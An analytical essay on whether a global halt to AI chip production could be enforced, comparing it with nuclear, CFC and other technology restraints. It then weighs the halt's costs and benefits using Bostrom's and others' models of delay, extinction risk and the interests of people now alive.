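Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have gone better than most people expected. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bans members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. In return, those members get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament.

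The NPT did not stop the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 from making more warheads, and the world total reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s before falling to roughly 12,000. These states also built more accurate missiles and put several warheads on each. The treaty suited them because it kept the number of nuclear-armed states small. Many of the countries best able to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, were American allies and could rely on American protection instead.

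Supporters of chip controls like the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because a leading-edge fab is harder to build than a simple atomic bomb. That is a good argument for keeping advanced chips from countries that don't make them, which export controls already attempt. But a worldwide halt would require the leading producers to give up their own production, and for that the NPT is closer to a counterexample, since the nuclear powers promised in 1968 to negotiate disarmament and still have their weapons. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

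### Whether these cases are typical

People who think AI can be stopped tend to cite technologies that societies managed to restrain. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose a promising one to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but not how often it works, because a list of ten cases of restraint could have come from twelve attempts or from two hundred.

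AI Impacts has so far examined three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and puts the value lost by not using such trials against Covid-19 in the same range. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering would cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Scientists avoided researching it until the editor of a climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold within two years.

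But nobody could have collected those trillions for themselves, because a cooler planet would benefit everyone and an earlier vaccine would have saved lives without necessarily earning its maker much more. Korzekwa considers this the main reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation, and says the real temptation may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. He expects the gains from AI to be easier to capture. The same AI Impacts page also lists cases the group has not yet studied. Restraint may not be needed to explain some of them, such as airships, which lost their passengers to aeroplanes.

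A fairer sample would include bans that failed. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use shells that spread poison gas, and Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915. They also banned dropping bombs from balloons for five years, and aircraft bombed cities in the First World War. The United States prohibited alcohol in 1920 and gave up in 1933. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon that companies could not freely export, but programmers abroad wrote their own, and the government dropped most of the controls by 2000. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but expanded its programme, which AI Impacts cites as the best example of a government breaking such a norm in secret. The West learned how large the programme was only when scientists defected around 1990.

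When failed bans are included, technologies with great military value or eager paying customers look much harder to stop. The sample is too small and too mixed to calculate a meaningful success rate, and in none of the cases did governments try to stop worldwide production of something that sells for hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A chip halt therefore has no direct precedent, but that is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

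### AI chips compared with the other cases

The table gives rough judgements for all the cases. "Detectable" refers to how easily outsiders could notice a violation.

| Case | Value to those who gave it up | Substitutes | Producers or users | Detectable? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Small then, huge later | Few | Dozens of laboratories | Hardly | About seven months |
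| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Small | Other virus research | A few laboratories | Yes, through grants | Three years, resumed in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | High, military | Underground tests | Three states, then five | Very easily | Since 1963, for all states since 1980 |
| Human cloning | Small | Fertility treatment | Any skilled clinic | Hardly | Since about 1997 |
| German nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Coal, gas, wind, imports | Four companies | Very easily | Since 2011 |
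| New American reactors | Billions a year | Coal, then gas | Dozens of utilities | Very easily | Few built since 1990 |
| Geoengineering | Trillions, but spread over everyone | Cutting emissions | No one yet | Easily at full scale | Not yet used |
| Vaccine trials by infection | Trillions, mostly to the public | Ordinary trials | Drug companies | Easily | Rare since the 1970s |
| CFCs | A few billion a year | Good ones | Dozens of factories | Yes, after years | Since 2010, with one large breach |
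| Fissile material for weapons | High, military | Old stockpiles | Nine states | With effort | About 30 years in five states |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | High, military | An ally's protection | Few capable states | With effort | Since 1970, with exceptions |
| AI chips | Hundreds of billions a year | Old chips, better algorithms | A handful of companies | Fabs yes, chips hardly | Untried |

AI chips have few producers, and fabs are easy to detect, both of which would make a halt easier to enforce. Only the nuclear cases are similar in both respects, and the nuclear producers were mostly governments, which no law could compel. If the governments concerned wanted to halt AI chip production, it would be physically easier to stop than most of the other technologies were.

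The value of AI chips and the lack of good substitutes would make a halt harder to sustain. In nearly every case that lasted, the people who gave something up could get most of what they wanted another way, or had never wanted it much. Old chips could serve as a substitute for some years, and for longer if algorithms kept improving. But if algorithms improved enough to make up for the missing chips, the halt would fail to stop AI. If they didn't, companies and armies would feel the shortage more each year. The ban on CFCs avoided this problem because the substitutes kept food cold without defeating the ban's purpose.

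Korzekwa writes that the nuclear lessons should apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that inspectors can track. Fabs fit that description. A half-built reactor is easy to recognise, he writes, but a data centre that trains an AI may look much like one that updates a search engine. He also writes that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, regulation as successful as that of CFCs, which had one large breach in its first decade, might not be enough.

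The 1963 test ban suggests that rival governments might more readily accept a ban that leaves them an alternative. They gave up atmospheric nuclear tests because they could continue testing underground. The closest equivalent for AI would be a ban on the largest training runs, since companies could keep buying chips to run their existing models. Governments that had accepted such a ban would find it harder to close the fabs later, because they would then lose the use of AI that had made the training ban acceptable.

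## Whether a lasting halt would be a catastrophe

A lasting halt might protect humanity from a dangerous technology, or it might deprive humanity of most of its future. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends on how dangerous AI is, whether the halt would eventually end, and whose interests count. Much of the reasoning on both sides comes from Nick Bostrom. In 2003 he argued that a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made humanity safer. In 2026 he argued that people now alive might gain from superintelligence even if it had a high chance of killing them.

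### Permanent stagnation

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. People could survive some of these catastrophes. One is permanent stagnation, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It has three forms:

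- Unrecovered collapse, in which civilisation loses much of its technology and never regains it.
- A plateau, in which progress levels off for good somewhere below maturity.
- Repeated collapse, in which civilisation keeps recovering but always falls back before it reaches maturity.

Bostrom counts a plateau as a catastrophe, even if life on it is comfortable, because he compares it with what humanity could have had, perhaps billions of years of longer and better lives spread over many galaxies. Someone who cares only about people now alive would see the plateau as ordinary life continuing.

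A lasting halt in chip production could count as permanent stagnation only if it never ended, most likely as a plateau. If fabs reopened after a century and progress continued from there, humanity would have lost a century of progress.

It is less clear whether a permanent halt to AI chips alone would qualify as a catastrophe if other technology kept advancing. It probably would by the letter of the definition, since an economy in which machines can do all the research should be far more productive than one in which they can't. But the loss also has to be drastic, and people might cure most diseases and settle other planets without advanced AI, only more slowly. In a comment on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, one reader guessed that a world without ageing is 50 to 100 years away with superintelligence and more than 1,000 years away without it. If that is right, a permanent halt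 would delay most of the benefits rather than destroy them.

But a halt that is both permanent and narrow is hard to imagine. Better phone chips and a better understanding of the brain would both make it easier to train AI without AI chips. Over centuries, governments would have to either let the halt fail or restrict more and more technology, which would bring the world closer to a true plateau.

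### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" argues that every year of delay in colonising space wastes energy from stars that could have supported an immense number of lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, each year of delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

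A simplified calculation gives the same figure. If the resources last a billion years and shrink evenly, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of them. One percentage point of extra risk also loses 1% of them on average.

This argument makes a temporary halt look cheap and a permanent one terrible. A 1% chance that a halt never ends costs about as much as a 1% chance of extinction. From this impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live, a halt is worthwhile if

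(1 − a₁)(1 − s)(1 − b) > 1 − a₀,

where a₀ is the risk from building superintelligence now, a₁ the risk from building it after the halt, s the chance that the halt never ends, and b the chance that something else destroys humanity while it lasts. Suppose that a₁, s and b are each 5%. The left side is then about 86%, so the halt is worthwhile if superintelligence now carries a 20% risk but not if it carries a 10% risk.

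Few people have tried to estimate s. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an essay about an earlier warning by Bostrom, puts the chance that people prevent AGI indefinitely at between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI is not very hard to build and that civilisation survives the next few decades. The chance would be higher once a worldwide halt had begun, because getting every government to stop is a large part of the difficulty.

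Matthew Barnett thinks that advocates of a long pause lean too heavily on "Astronomical Waste". In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he identifies four assumptions behind it:

1. Value grows in proportion to resources, so two galaxies are twice as good as one.
2. Existing people are replaceable. If everyone died painlessly and a different civilisation carried on their work, nothing would be lost.
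3. Delay does not change how valuable the eventual civilisation would be.
4. A benefit in the distant future counts as much as the same benefit today.

Barnett finds none of the four overwhelmingly compelling and thinks an argument that needs all of them is weak. He objects most to the third. Over a million years, cultural and biological change could make our descendants so different from us that we might not value what they built. Anyone who thinks human values are fragile enough to be lost through AI should also worry about losing them during a long delay.

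The objection is strong against a delay of a million years but weak against a delay of fifty years, because values changed considerably in the twentieth century without making the future worthless. Dropping the first assumption does not clearly help Barnett either. If a second galaxy adds less value than the first, losing 1% of all resources to delay matters even less, while extinction would still mean losing everything. But the distant future would then outweigh the present by less, so the deaths of people now alive would count for more.

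The fourth assumption matters most for the length of a halt. If a benefit loses 1% of its value for each year people wait, a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million.

Barnett also points out that people who want a long pause to protect the distant future could end up endangering it. A government strong enough to keep AI away for centuries might become permanent, and its citizens might come to see a world without progress as natural and desirable. Eventually some other disaster could kill everyone. He doesn't find this scenario particularly plausible.

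### The interests of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing and most diseases.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It uses five quantities:

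- m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year without superintelligence.
- m₁ is the chance of dying each year after a successful launch.
- q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after a successful launch.
- x is the chance that the launch kills everyone.

If the yearly chance of death stays constant at m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years. Without superintelligence, the expected value of a life is therefore q₀/m₀. With it, the expected value is (1 − x) · q₁/m₁, because people get the longer life only if the launch succeeds. Launching is better when

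(1 − x) · q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀,

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q₀ m₁)/(q₁ m₀).

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% would die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes, and people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If quality of life stayed the same, the limit would be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%.

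The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. The limit also rests on the assumption that everyone benefits, which one commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* questioned. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the average gain would be a few hours per person, and hardly any risk would be worth taking.

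Bostrom replied to another commenter that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He left much out of the model. For example, most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even though it would not lower their life expectancy.

### How long to wait for safer AI

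A halt could give researchers time to make AI safer. Bostrom therefore assumes in his next model that the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Waiting lowers the risk from AI, but some people die before they can benefit. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or at once if this is negative. It follows that the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), however high it was at the start.

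| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, starting risk 20% | Best wait, starting risk 50% | Best wait, starting risk 80% | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

A wait of more than ten years is justified only if the starting risk is high and progress in safety is slow or moderate. So long a wait isn't justified if progress is fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, or if it is very slow, because people die during the wait and safety improves little.

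These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom applies a death rate of 2.5% a year to everyone. That rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but most deaths come late in life. A short delay should be judged by how many people would die during it, and at 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's people die each year. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, and the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk was about 6%, which would take roughly eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, which shortens the wait a little, but even by Bostrom's own standard a pause of about a decade could make sense.

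Impatience can also lengthen the best wait. If people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, extra centuries of life count for much less, but the risk of dying at the launch is still immediate. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, this impatience raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the best wait is zero again.

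Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before wide use. On this view, a production halt would come too early, because researchers would spend it studying weaker systems.

This conflicts with MIRI's view that people will get only one chance. If a system is too dangerous to study, having it in the laboratory doesn't help, and the early years are the only safe time to work.

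*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a similar trade-off for a laboratory and finds that a pause is worth more if the laboratory devotes a larger share of its work to safety. A production halt would not guarantee that companies do this. Companies short of chips might use them to serve paying customers instead of for safety research, and safety would then improve less per year of the halt than Bostrom's formula assumes.

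Medical progress could make a long halt less harmful to people now alive. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of death that they now face in less than ten years. Cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later, might have a similar effect if it worked, though he notes that very few people sign up for it.

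### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several concern partial pauses. A government might exempt its military, for instance, so that work on AI continued with more emphasis on weapons and less public scrutiny. A complete worldwide halt would avoid this, at least for new chips. Other items on his list would still apply:

- If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
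- A recession may make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, which would increase conflict.
- The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
- The machinery of enforcement may push governments towards totalitarian rule.
- A brief moratorium may harden into a permanent ban.

In the comments, a supporter of a pause replied that the world economy had prospered before AGI and did not depend on it. That is true of AGI, but so much money now goes into AI chips and data centres that suddenly closing the fabs could well cause a recession. The commenter also asked why we should expect more advanced AI to reduce other dangers instead of adding to them. Bostrom's claim assumes AI that people can control, which is what the pause is supposed to achieve.

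Bostrom thinks an international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue elsewhere. A company that pauses alone has to resume once a competitor catches up.

He also describes how a halt could continue without anyone wanting it to be permanent. Leaders could keep putting off restarting AI, just as a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water may keep hesitating at the edge. Even if each leader was consistent, the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to wait a few more decades. After those decades, similar people would have replaced them.

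Bostrom's own model avoids this flaw as long as safety keeps improving, because after one year the risk has fallen and the best remaining wait is a year shorter. Another commenter thought the model did have the flaw, since its answer might be three more years every time someone used it. If safety research stalled during a halt, the date for ending the halt could keep moving back.

### Objections to leaving out the future

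The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper is reckless. His main objection is that it ignores future generations, whose importance Bostrom had spent much of his career defending. Bostrom says openly that he has left them for later work. Häggström answers that this lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while others use it to justify an AI race, and that someone might build a dangerous AI before the later work appears.

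Häggström also argues that the paper reduces what people want to how long and how well they live. He thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does not mention consent, whereas Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

Bostrom told critics in the comments that the view he analysed is not his complete position. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that it is useful to work out its consequences separately. This is a fair defence of the method. But the paper sometimes states conclusions, such as that surgery is the right comparison, without mentioning these limits, so readers could easily miss them.

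Several commenters tried to show that morality must consider more than the interests of existing people. One pointed out that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to justify risking everyone's death for a slim chance of immortality. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had found a potion with a 95% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. Drinking it would have raised their life expectancy from 40 years to 70, but we would probably not exist.

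Another commenter compared a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone to a plan to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Both give the same average life expectancy. The plan sounds monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to the plan because its outcome is so unequal. His reply explains why the plan seems worse than the gamble, but does not address the point that the gamble could end humanity.

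The same commenter also reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people care a little about the future and would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to eleven years. The risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%, and people can still expect about 1,000 more years of life. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the best wait is at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

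Commenters disagree about how much people care about distant generations. One cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. Another answered that governments plan to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile. Both can be right, since a person may spend little on the distant future and still not want humanity to end. A modest concern of this kind is enough to lengthen a pause from months to years.

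### The risk that builds up while waiting

Nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers would remain during a halt. If the chance that one of them destroys humanity is h each year, the total risk after t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t.

Nobody knows h, and the rates below are only illustrations.

| Yearly risk | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
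| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

At a risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year halt adds little danger, but a thousand-year halt would more likely than not end in disaster. A delay of ten million years, the figure in "Astronomical Waste", would be far more dangerous. Even at 1 in 870,000 a year, the upper limit Rodriguez used for the risk of natural extinction, humanity would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting that long. Bostrom's figure is therefore a measure of how much safety is worth, not advice to wait millions of years.

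*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the background risk that slowly accumulates during a delay with the single large risk of launching AGI. It finds that waiting makes sense only while each year raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the yearly background risk, h. If the risk from AI falls at a constant rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to h/(h + r).

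If h is 0.1% and AI risk falls by 10% a year, humanity would wait until the risk reached about 0.9%. Starting from 20%, that would take 29 years. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's model for existing people gave a wait of eight months. Caring about the whole future therefore favours a much longer halt, though it would last decades rather than millennia.

The same formula can include the risk that a halt becomes permanent. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year that people give up on advanced AI for good. The combined yearly risk is then 0.6%, and the best wait falls from 29 years to about 12. For someone who values the distant future, making sure that a halt can end may be as valuable as making AI safer during it.

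Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. If so, companies and governments might restart chip production before doing so was in humanity's interest.

### A very long halt that ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, Bostrom's own arithmetic favours a halt. At a 99% risk, launching superintelligence now would give people an average of 14 more years of life (1% of 1,400), compared with 40 if nobody launched it. If safety improved by 10% a year, it would be best to wait about 16 years. If safety did not improve, superintelligence should never be launched.

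A very long halt would also be better for future generations on these assumptions. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand-year halt, compared with 1% if it built superintelligence now. Even if building AI after the halt still carried a 50% risk, humanity's overall chance of survival would be about 18%.

Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest that people genetically engineered for extraordinary intelligence could help the world through the transition. Such people would take at least twenty years to grow up, so the halt would have to last a generation or more, and genetics and medicine would have to keep advancing in the meantime.

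The disagreement with Bostrom is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is now, and less about whether humanity should never build superintelligence. Someone who puts the risk at 99% can accept a considerable chance of permanent stagnation, but very little if they put it at 5%.

The beliefs needed to start such a halt could make it harder to end. Bostrom expects a moratorium to last too long if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence, and thinks an overlong moratorium is less likely if officials adopt it for practical reasons. But governments would probably close the world's fabs only if they were very frightened. If Yudkowsky and Soares's engineered geniuses concluded decades later that they could build superintelligence safely, they would have to persuade people who had grown up believing that it would kill them all.
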